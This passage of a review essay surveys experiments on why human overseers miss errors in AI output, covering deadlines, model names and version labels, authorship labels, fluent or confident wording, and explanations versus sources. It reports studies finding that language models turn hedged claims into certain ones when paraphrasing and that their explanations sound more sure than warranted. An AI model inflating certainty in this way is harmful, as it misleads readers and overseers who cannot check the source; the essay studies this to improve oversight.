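That comment doesn't describe the group as a whole. Among participants who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT beside each verdict, the time limit reduced both the share of their own mistakes that they corrected with good advice and the share of their correct answers that they kept against bad advice. They had become worse at telling good advice from bad. If they had simply followed the AI more, they would have used more of its good advice too. The evidence that they resisted bad advice less is stronger, because when Haduong and Smith modelled all the groups together, pressure had no clear effect on the use of good advice.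 Participants also had no booking record or other source to consult, so the experiment can't show whether hurried people skip that kind of check.

The evidence that a deadline reduces scrutiny is therefore mixed. Under a deadline, people accepted wrong advice more often when it was there from the start, as in the alien task, and sometimes when they had to answer before seeing it, as with the hotel reviews. They didn't accept it measurably more often when they had to ask for it, and pathologists abandoned correct judgements no more often under a deadline. None of these four experiments recorded what people looked at, so how much people checked the advice has to be inferred from how often they accepted it when it was wrong.

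### Handing over more of the work

Shaw and Nave's participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and they did so no more often under a deadline. But people can also hand over more of a task each time they use a system. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 40 freelance developers, who built small web applications using any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded screens and keystrokes, then used a language model to estimate how many steps each developer would have needed without AI. The score is the share of steps saved, so a developer who took six steps instead of ten would score 0.4.

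The average score was 0.451 for developers with one hour and 0.308 for those with four. The hurried group also reused the AI's output more directly and went back and forth with it less, which could mean less scrutiny. However, Padmakumar and colleagues were testing their score and assumed that time pressure increases reliance. If the score hadn't risen, they would have had reason to doubt the score, so the experiment is weak evidence for that assumption. Two simpler measures, the share of AI-written code that developers kept and their own reports of mental effort, didn't differ significantly between the groups. The researchers didn't plant bugs, so it is unknown whether the hurried developers let more through.

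There is little evidence here that people in a hurry consult AI more often, but somewhat better evidence that they let it do more of the work once they are using it.

### Extra time that goes unused

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) suggests that whether more time leads people to check more depends on where they start. In the experiment, 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of varying reliability and write an essay defending their decision. Some had a chatbot that could answer questions about the documents, available for the first third of the time, the last third or throughout. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on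 whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

| Average essay score | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when they had 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes the order reversed. The chatbot's effect clearly depended on the time available, but some individual comparisons are less certain. With 10 minutes, early access was significantly better than late access but not than no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no difference in essay score was significant on its own. The low score for late access with 10 minutes is unsurprising, because the chatbot appeared with just over three minutes left and 38% of that group said they couldn't use it effectively.

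The people without a chatbot scored less than half as much with 10 minutes as with 30. In all, hurry made unaided work worse in four of the five experiments that measured it, so the loss of ability is the best supported of the three effects. The exception was the first alien experiment, where people who had no AI scored 0.58 without timers and 0.59 with them.

Zhi and colleagues also logged which documents people opened. Among people who began without the chatbot, those with 30 minutes consulted many more documents while writing than those with 10. Among people who had the chatbot from the start, the extra time made little difference to how many documents they consulted or how many arguments they found beyond those the chatbot gave them. The extra time added 0.28 such arguments with early access and 0.07 with constant access, compared with 1.80 with late access and 2.10 with no chatbot. With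 30 minutes, people with constant access correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for people without a chatbot.

This is the closest any of these experiments came to observing verification directly, and it is discouraging for oversight. An overseer always starts from the AI's output, much like the participants who had the chatbot from the beginning, so a longer deadline alone may not lead her to check the sources. But these participants were writing their own essays, and nobody had asked them to find errors. Zhi and colleagues planted no errors and never saw the chatbot misrepresent a document in their own tests, so participants who didn't go back to the documents may have missed very little.

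### Money and feedback

People can check AI answers more closely when they have a reason to. In Study 3, which had no time limit, Shaw and Nave gave 238 of 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, which is still less than half, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't just become more suspicious of every answer.

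Because the study combined rewards with feedback, it can't show which of them helped. The hotel-review experiment suggests that money alone may not be enough. When participants stood to lose 80 cents for each wrong answer, they spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. However, that task is close to guesswork, so extra effort may not have been able to improve their accuracy.

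Feedback also gave the puzzle-solvers a real track record for the chatbot, because anyone who followed it and then saw "incorrect" learned that it could be wrong. Few overseers get such feedback, since a review is usually unnecessary when someone already knows the right answer. It is also unknown whether rewards and feedback would work as well under a 30-second limit, because no group received them with that limit.

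### One reputation for everyone

None of these experiments varied the model's reputation, so they can't show whether people in a hurry rely more on a famous name. Zhi and colleagues told everyone with access that the chatbot was a version of ChatGPT. Rosbach and colleagues used a program with no public reputation, which they had trained themselves. Haduong and Smith kept their system's accuracy secret, and Swaroop and colleagues made sure the first two recommendations were right so early mistakes wouldn't put people off. The developers in Padmakumar and colleagues' study chose their own tools, perhaps partly by reputation, but nobody assigned them a better-known or lesser-known one. We also lack this evidence for annotators, who work to a time limit in some training experiments.

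The theory of heuristic processing predicts that people who lack time will rely on easy cues, such as a model's name. The nearest test is Shaw and Nave's Study 2, in which participants answered questions about how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more were much more likely to follow the chatbot's advice. If hurry made people fall back on their general opinion of AI, this link should have been stronger under the 30-second limit, but it was about the same. The test is indirect because the questions were about AI in general rather than a particular model or maker, and participants answered them after the puzzles, when the chatbot may already have changed their minds.

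## Model names, version labels and the words "written by AI"

Other researchers have varied a system's reputation without giving people a deadline. They show people the same system or text, change only what they say about its origin, and compare the judgements.

A label that raises a rating doesn't necessarily make people miss errors. The lawyer might give a summary four out of five if it came from a famous model and three if it came from a student project, yet find the invented citation either way. Most of these experiments measured ratings of work with no planted errors, so they couldn't test whether the label made people miss them.

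### The same model, oversold or undersold

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 American crowdworkers a chatbot and a page describing it. The chatbot ran on one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. The page gave a model's name, its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the model's rank on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

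A third of the participants read about the model they were actually using. Another third, the oversold group, read about a stronger model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might think it was GPT-5. The undersold group read about a weaker one. Everyone had to pass a short quiz about what they had read before starting. They then used the chatbot to recreate a target picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and make up funny phrases to fit sets of letters.

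Before the tasks, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and the undersold group rated it at 4.79. Their average ratings for usefulness and ease of use were 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. After the tasks, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, but a gap remained.

That is striking because the oversold group had worse models. The design could not oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest, so two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model and two thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. If people had judged only by what they saw, the undersold group should have finished with the higher ratings. However, the main text reports a significance test only for the gap before the tasks, so it is unclear how reliable the gap after them is.

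According to the paper's account of its procedure, participants filled in the first questionnaire before they saw the page. If so, the page couldn't have caused the first gap. The account probably has the order wrong, since the rest of the paper presents these ratings as a response to the page, and chance would rarely produce such a large gap in perceived intelligence (p = 0.0009).

The groups also worked differently, mainly on the phrase task. Oversold participants sent more and shorter messages than undersold participants and mostly gave orders, while undersold participants treated the model more like a partner. The phrases that oversold participants submitted were about twice as similar to the model's wording (0.32 against 0.17, where 1 is an exact copy).

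Reputation might explain this, since a reviewer may edit less when she thinks the author is good. But the groups also had different models, which could explain it too. The score compares a submission with the model's whole message, so if a stronger model tends to offer ten phrases at once, someone who copies one of them word for word still gets a low score. On the job message, similarity was close to its maximum in every group. The model's first draft already met the requirements, and people seem to have submitted it nearly unchanged whatever the page had told them.

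The page made no measurable difference to the quality of the finished work, which depended only on the model's true strength. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades agreed with human raters' about as well as the raters agreed with one another, which was only weakly (a correlation of about 0.3). The finding offers limited reassurance about oversight, because the participants were producing something with a model that did most of the work, whereas an overseer decides whether to accept what the model has made. Morabito and colleagues point out that in tasks like the overseer's, a change in trust becomes a change in results "almost by definition".

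They also looked at what made people revise their opinion of a model. The quality of the work had no significant effect. People's opinion rose if the model had met their expectations, or if they had come to feel more capable of doing the tasks with it. The first link isn't surprising, because meeting expectations is close to the same thing as earning a better opinion. The lack of a link with quality matters more, because a track record is supposed to correct a reputation. These participants presumably didn't know how good their work was, and an overseer who never checks doesn't know either. Her impression of the system's track record may then reflect what she expected of it more than how often it was right.

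### "New" and "advanced"

The description page combined a name, a date and several scores. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) used a much simpler cue, a label reading "old" or "new". They had 48 people try pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in the label and in details such as colour and font.

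Depending on the device, up to 77% of people preferred the version labeled "new". The label raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. The chatbot result is harder to interpret. People rated the version they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other, but some of that difference would appear without any label, because people naturally give higher ratings to what they prefer. People who were comfortable with new technology also showed the bias.

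Participants tried both versions, so they may have guessed which one the researchers hoped they would like. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dell and colleagues in which people were given two identical options and tended to prefer the one they thought the researcher had made.

The label also had a small effect on performance. People missed their target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse. This resembles a placebo effect, in which a treatment with no active ingredient helps because the patient expects it to. Ma and colleagues summarise work by Kosch and colleagues that found a placebo effect for AI. People rated a system differently after reading that it contained sophisticated adaptive AI, although it had no such feature. A reviewer who hears that her tool has a new version could also see improvements that aren't there.

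Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, tested whether a system's description changes how far people follow its verdicts. They gave 42 students from computer science courses a practice job interview. Some days later, the students saw scores for how concise and anxious their answers had been. The students believed an AI had produced the scores, but trained people had.

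Half the students read that a graduate student had built the AI with a simple algorithm and 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta had built it with a neural network and 63 million news articles. The description also labelled the model "Basic" or "Advanced". Before reading the description, the students had scored six of their own answers. When they scored the same answers again with the AI's scores in view, those with the "advanced" AI shifted their scores further towards the AI's (p = 0.004). They were also more willing to use its advice in future interviews.

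Their answers to a questionnaire about trust didn't differ significantly. With only 21 people in each group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Still, this result is a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone, since people can give a system more weight without reporting more trust in it.

This is closer to oversight than rating a chatbot is, because the students changed their own verdicts. But it doesn't show that they made more mistakes. The scores came from careful human work, and it is reasonable to give more weight to a system you have reason to think is better. The reason was false here, but the students couldn't have known that. To show harm, Chu and colleagues would have had to include wrong scores and count how often each group adopted them.

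The cue is also less prominent in most workplaces. Chu and colleagues made students retake a quiz on the description until they got every question right, while a reviewer may see the model's name only in a corner of the screen. But she may have been hearing about that model for years, which could affect her more than reading a single page would.

### Where readers look

An *authorship label* is a statement that a human or an AI made a piece of work. In an experiment, it may be false. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people without medical training 12 answers to health questions, some written by health professionals and the others by GPT-4o. The researchers labeled each answer as human-authored or AI-generated regardless of who had written it.

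People's trust averaged 3.80 out of 5 for answers labelled as human and 3.67 for answers labelled as AI. The real author made a bigger difference in the opposite direction, with answers from GPT-4o averaging 3.85 and those from professionals 3.62. So people trusted the AI's answers more, but trusted an answer less if they thought an AI had written it. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the same two effects in an online survey of 142 people. Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, likewise found that people preferred AI answers to popular questions, but much less when they knew the source.

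A difference of 0.13 points is small. The eye-tracking results are more interesting. People's eyes stopped more often on the label when it said the answer came from a human, and more often on the answer when the label said it came from AI.

Skitka could only infer that her students hadn't looked at the gauges, but Sun and colleagues directly recorded how much people looked at the content. They looked less when the label was reassuring, as we would expect if they were partly relying on the label instead of checking.

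But nobody opened a source to verify the answers, and a reader can study a false claim about a drug for a long time without finding out that it is false. The answers had no planted errors, so it is unknown whether the extra attention would have helped people catch any. People may also look more often at a text because it confuses them. Every answer had a label, so the experiment can't show whether the human label made people relax or the AI label put them on guard.

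### Bad arguments under a human name

An experiment with flawed texts and an unlabelled group can help with the last two problems. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate how logical 32 comments on news articles were. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people in Nepal should stay afraid of snakes because they always had been. Participants knew that the study was about fallacies and read a short introduction to them first. Each person saw the same authorship label on every comment, or no label. People had in fact written all the comments with help from AI.

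| Label | Average rating of flawed comments (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

The human label made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label. People who saw no label rated them about 1.4 points higher than flawed comments, while people who saw the human label rated them only about 0.5 points higher. If the label had just made people like the writer more, it should have raised the scores of sound comments too.

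People rated flawed comments about the same with the AI label as with no label. This suggests that the human label made people relax and the AI label did little to make them more careful. People who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, or roughly six seconds per comment. They were just as confident in their judgements as people who saw the other labels.

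This experiment came closest to measuring missed errors, but readers may have noticed the bad reasoning and forgiven it because they expect a person's casual comments to be a bit loose. That would also affect only the flawed comments. The shorter times count against this explanation, though not strongly. Rating a comment is also different from deciding to approve it, although the average rating for flawed comments did move from below the middle of the scale to above it. The effect is several times as large as in the other experiments with authorship labels, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

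An overseer of AI output usually knows that an AI wrote it, so the human label matters mainly when the work reaches her through a colleague. Nahar and colleagues found that people took "human with AI assistance" to mean that AI had polished a person's ideas, and they were as lenient with such work as with purely human work. If a junior lawyer hands in an AI-written summary and says he had some help from AI, his supervisor may be just as lenient with an invented citation in it.

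### Small effects, and none

In other experiments, the label mattered much less. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which someone asked for health advice. The advice came from a nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. People rated its credibility at 3.53 out of 5 when it came from the nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. These averages cover two of the conversations, one about diet and one about chest pain.

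The source accounted for about 3% of the variation in these ratings, and about 1% of the variation in whether people thought the patient should take the advice. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered more than the source on the second question. People were less willing to endorse advice that sounded wrong, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. All of the advice was accurate, so people who rejected it because of its source or because it sounded wrong relied on it too little.

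The AI nurse did no better than ChatGPT, despite being described as a specialist. Landrum and colleagues suggest that familiarity may have helped ChatGPT. If so, its well-known name made up for its lack of a specialism, but the experiment can't separate the effects of familiarity and specialism because it had no unknown general chatbot or famous specialist one. People who were sceptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as more competent than other people did.

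In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that labels had no significant effect on persuasion. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a policy expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label lowered this increase by about one point compared with the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 2.9 points to an increase of 0.8. Labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

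The study was reasonably large and careful, and most people believed the labels, so a large general penalty for AI text is unlikely, at least for arguments like these. But both labels described an expert source, so they differed less than "Basic" and "Advanced" do. The researchers had also corrected any factual errors in the messages. In the fallacy experiment, the label made no difference to sound comments either, so the two results are compatible. A label could matter much more for bad work than for good work, and an experiment that used only good work would miss this.

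The Debrief's *AI-generated content* reports a Chinese experiment in which 433 people rated eight social media posts about topics such as food safety and heart health, with or without a notice that an AI had generated the post. The notice made true posts less credible and false posts more credible. If this holds up, such a notice makes people worse at judging both. This result conflicts with the fallacy experiment, where the AI label had little effect on bad arguments. With only eight posts, a few unusual ones could have produced the pattern, and ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* notes that attitudes to AI in China may differ from those in the West.

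*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025), a survey of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, also suggests that reputation matters little. Students who thought ChatGPT had a better reputation trusted it slightly more (a correlation of 0.23), but reputation no longer predicted trust once the analysis accounted for six other opinions about ChatGPT, including how expert it seemed.

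This is weak evidence against an effect of reputation. A good reputation probably raises trust largely by making a system seem expert. If the analysis holds perceived expertise constant, it leaves out that part of the effect. The students also all rated the same famous product, so its reputation can't have varied much between them. A researcher would have to vary the name to measure its effect.

### Does the maker matter?

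Hardly any studies have changed only the stated maker of an AI system. Chu and colleagues named Meta in one description and a graduate student in the other, but they also changed the algorithm and the training data. Morabito and colleagues used models from two companies but never presented one company's model as the other's.

There is more research on how people feel about the makers of AI systems, especially in China, where users can choose between domestic and American systems. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) surveyed users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT there. The survey asked people whether they find DeepSeek professional and reliable, and whether they trusted it before they first used it. The answers can show that DeepSeek has a reputation, but not whether people check its output less because of that reputation.

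*Which AI do you trust?*, by Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang in Melbourne Asia Review, describes interviews with 20 AI users in Shanghai. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese systems, but rarely for technical reasons. Some wanted their data to stay in the country, and a teacher said that using a Chinese model felt like supporting her own team. One graduate student used DeepSeek to keep her data from the American government, but used ChatGPT to complain about her university so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A lawyer thought ChatGPT was franker about the Chinese government's shortcomings.

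These users trusted different makers with different things, most of which had little to do with whether an answer was correct. Someone who prefers DeepSeek because of where it stores her data may still check every figure it gives her, so a preference for a maker is not evidence of overreliance.

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same faulty output under two makers' names, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and counted the errors they missed.

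## Fluent and confident wording as a substitute for evidence

An overseer who knows nothing about a system or its maker can still judge its output by how well it reads and how sure it sounds. The invented decision in the lawyer's summary was both well written and confidently worded. Fluency and confidence are evidence that output is correct only if correct output has them more often than wrong output does.

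Many experiments on wording, like most of those on labels, measure only whether readers prefer or believe an answer. A reader can prefer a well-written answer without believing it, or doubt an answer without finding the error in it.

### Why fluency is weaker evidence than it was

Before language models, people usually had to know a subject to write about it well. Someone who had never studied tax law would misuse its terms, so a smooth summary of a tax appeal was some evidence that its writer understood the case. A language model can write just as smoothly about a ruling that never happened. Developers first train it to predict the next word of existing text. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues point out in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) that this training rewards coherent and plausible text more than true text.

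Suppose that 10% of a system's answers are wrong and 95% of its correct answers are fluent. If *f* is the share of wrong answers that are fluent, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a fluent answer is wrong:

*0.10 × f / (0.10 × f + 0.90 × 0.95)*

| Share of wrong answers that are fluent | Chance that a fluent answer is wrong | Chance that a clumsy answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5.5% | 52.6% |
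| 94% | 9.9% | 11.8% |

These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real model. In the first case, fluency is useful because a reviewer with 1,000 answers could check only the 95 clumsy ones and still reach 50 of the 100 errors. In the second case, a fluent answer is almost as likely to be wrong as any other. Six of the 51 clumsy answers are wrong, so checking those is hardly better than checking 51 at random.

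In scientific writing, the link between elaborate prose and quality may even have reversed. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the complexity of papers' language with how well other scientists rated the work. More complex writing went with higher ratings in papers written without a language model, but with lower ratings in papers written with a model's help. Complexity isn't the same as fluency, and this correlation doesn't show that using a model made the research worse. But a reviewer who still takes elaborate prose as a good sign would judge the model-assisted papers less accurately than one who ignores it.

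Readers can still recognise some false answers. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had ChatGPT write one true and two false answers to each of 54 questions. When the question was what colour the sun looks from space, the true answer was white, the subtle fabrication was "a pale violet hue", and the gross one was neon green, which space agencies had supposedly kept secret. Of the 419 participants, 207 saw no warning that the answers might be inaccurate. They rated the accuracy of the true answers at 3.98 out of 5, the subtle fabrications at 3.29 and the gross ones at 2.56, on a scale that started at 1. Even the subtle fabrications therefore scored above the middle of the scale. These ratings measure belief, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone looked anything up.

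People who rate AI output may lean more on surface cues as the work gets harder. Oliveira and colleagues had evaluators judge several models over three rounds without knowing which model was which, so they couldn't go by reputation. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on the form of the answers and accepted more wrong answers that were well written. They also tended to blur criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. The evidence is mostly qualitative, and the rating forms changed between rounds along with the tasks, so the harder material may not be the only cause.

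### How sure readers are, and how sure they should be

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers can serve as a measure of its internal confidence, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of that confidence the text conveys to readers. In their first experiment, 122 people saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

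People generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were, and they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, participants had more confidence in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information about errors that the text didn't convey.

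In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that differed in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right from wrong. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". These readers mostly lacked the knowledge to spot a false step, even though a longer explanation gave them more to check. Many of the questions came from professional exams.

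Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models' explanations sound too sure. Training on human preferences may favour the detailed explanations that people like, or a model that has written an answer may continue with text that supports it, whether the answer is right or wrong. The study tested neither reason, but the second would explain why a model's explanation is weak evidence for its answer.

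Readers were much less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am somewhat sure". The researchers had varied these phrases regardless of the model's internal confidence, so they then picked out the cases in which the phrase matched that confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

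However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. With matched wording, they had a better idea of which answers to doubt, but they didn't know which answers to choose instead.

That is less of a problem for an overseer, who can reject or check an output without already knowing the right answer. But the participants had only the model's text and their own knowledge, so the experiment can't show whether more doubt would have led to more checking.

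How much a reader relies on an AI system also depends on her confidence in her own view. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful model persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. Reliance fell to about chance only when people were very confident in their own answer and also received feedback that the model kept being unhelpful, and hurried overseers often lack both that confidence and that feedback.

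### "It's definitely" in four languages

People may also decide whether to check an answer at all by how confident it sounds. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) came close to measuring this decision. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The study had 45 bilingual participants for each of French, German and Japanese, and each saw half the questions in English and half in the other language.

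When an answer opened with strong certainty, people chose to rely on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied even more on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is…". Leaving out any sign of doubt is therefore enough for people to skip the check, even if the system doesn't claim certainty.

The researchers separately had three models answer exam questions and include a phrase showing how sure they were. In English, GPT-4o was wrong 11% of the time when it used strong wording, compared with 19% overall. For the larger of two Llama models, the figures were 36% and 33%. Strong wording was therefore some indication of accuracy in GPT-4o's answers but not in the Llama model's, and a reader can't tell from a phrase like "it's definitely" which of these models wrote it.

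Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk by multiplying the two rates, which for GPT-4o gave about 7% in English (0.66 × 0.11) and 12% in Japanese (0.79 × 0.15). These are not observed error rates. The calculation assumes that people rely on strong wording equally often whether the answer is right or wrong, and it combines geography questions with exam questions. The participants also never saw a full answer, which might have given them other reasons to doubt it.

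The Japanese result shows why adding hedges may not be enough. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is a normal part of polite Japanese and so is a weaker sign of doubt.

### Certainty that wasn't in the source

An overseer often reads a model's summary or simplification of a person's writing. A claim in it may sound certain only because the model dropped a "may" or a "suggests". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that mentioned lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature of a scan. A model's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause.

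Five models paraphrased 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as news and the medical ones for patients. Another model then compared each rewrite with the original, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one sounded more certain. People often disagree about such comparisons, but when 129 people judged a sample, the judging model's judgements were closer to their average than a typical person's were.

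Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of the rewrites changed how certain the sentence sounded. The rate was highest for news rewriting, at 44% to 75%. In the scientific sentences, three of the five models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them, and the other two did both about equally. In the medical sentences, four of the five strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, while Llama 3.3 did the opposite.

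Larger models did this too. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the news rewrites, and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 70%. GPT-5.4 changed 46%, but about two thirds of its changes made the claim sound less certain. Human-written news versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals 24% of the time by the same measure. That isn't a controlled comparison, since journalists may have had other information and goals.

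The changes can build up when a text is rewritten several times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first rewrite. Instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty reduced the problem, but about 40% of the scientific rewrites still changed the strength of the claim. With those instructions, the models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them. This removes the bias toward stronger claims, but readers still can't trust any particular sentence.

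In whole abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, mostly by making them sound more certain. In the medical reports, they changed only 2% to 5%. The researchers have tested this measure for longer texts less thoroughly against human judgement.

The rewriting experiments didn't involve readers, so they don't show how many people would notice the stronger wording. The stronger sentence is normal English, so a reader can't tell that it was changed unless she compares it with the source. If the lawyer's summary states that a court "held" something, she can't tell from the summary alone whether the judge had only suggested it.

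### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

Explanations and links to sources are supposed to give readers something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which had no reputation to go by. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was right on half the questions. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

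| What came with the answer | Follow rate, correct answers | Follow rate, wrong answers | Rating of a wrong answer's justification (1–7) | Confidence after seeing a wrong answer (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.81 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.51 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 3.90 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.44 | 5.61 |

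Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, right or wrong. Sources made people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. The rates at which people accepted wrong answers were all high, partly because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed.

People preferred one format but caught more errors with another. They thought explanations justified wrong answers about as well as right ones (5.51 against 5.52). They rated wrong answers with only sources much lower and rejected more of them. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong, so anyone who chose a design by surveying satisfaction or confidence would have chosen the wrong one.

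Checking may not fully explain why sources help people reject wrong answers, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Among people who saw a wrong answer with sources, those who opened a source rejected the answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. When there were no sources to open, people rejected wrong answers about 20% of the time. Careful people may be more likely to click, so clicking may not explain the whole gap between 37% and 24%.

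Even people who opened a source, which is only the first step in checking an answer, accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. They spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question, about twice as long as people who didn't open a source. A deadline would presumably make people open sources less often, though the experiment didn't have one.

All of Theta's sources were real and relevant. An invented source might have the opposite effect, because several participants wrote that they found an answer more credible just because it cited sources.

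*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews other evidence that AI answers can discourage checking. In one study it covers, people with access to AI checked fewer facts when answering medical questions and did worse. In another, chatbot users were confident even when their accuracy was low, and some explained that the answers "sounded reasonable".

Readers do react to some errors they can see. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to a question about Brazil but put the country's population at 213 million out of 430 million, about half. People accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. People also accepted most of the self-contradictory answers even though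 they could have found the contradictions without an outside source.

A persuasive tone seems to matter less than having an explanation at all. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group got no explanation, while the others got one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

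The explanations made no clear difference to the accuracy of people's decisions. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for the persuasive style could be due to chance, and reliance dropped back with the extreme style, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Much of the extra reliance seems to have been on wrong predictions, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. People also took longest to decide after reading the extreme explanations.

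This study made it hard for explanations to help. The table already contained all the facts, so an explanation could only interpret them, and participants had no source to open. They did learn after each decision whether they had been right, which should have helped them notice bad advice. The results fit Kim and colleagues' finding that an explanation can make people accept an answer without helping them judge it.

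### What calibrated confidence would require

It can still be useful for a system to report how confident it is. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the share of answers that are right, so that a system reporting 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. An overseer could use that figure in the checking rule as a 20% probability of error. This would be more useful than a reputation because it would apply to the particular output she is judging.

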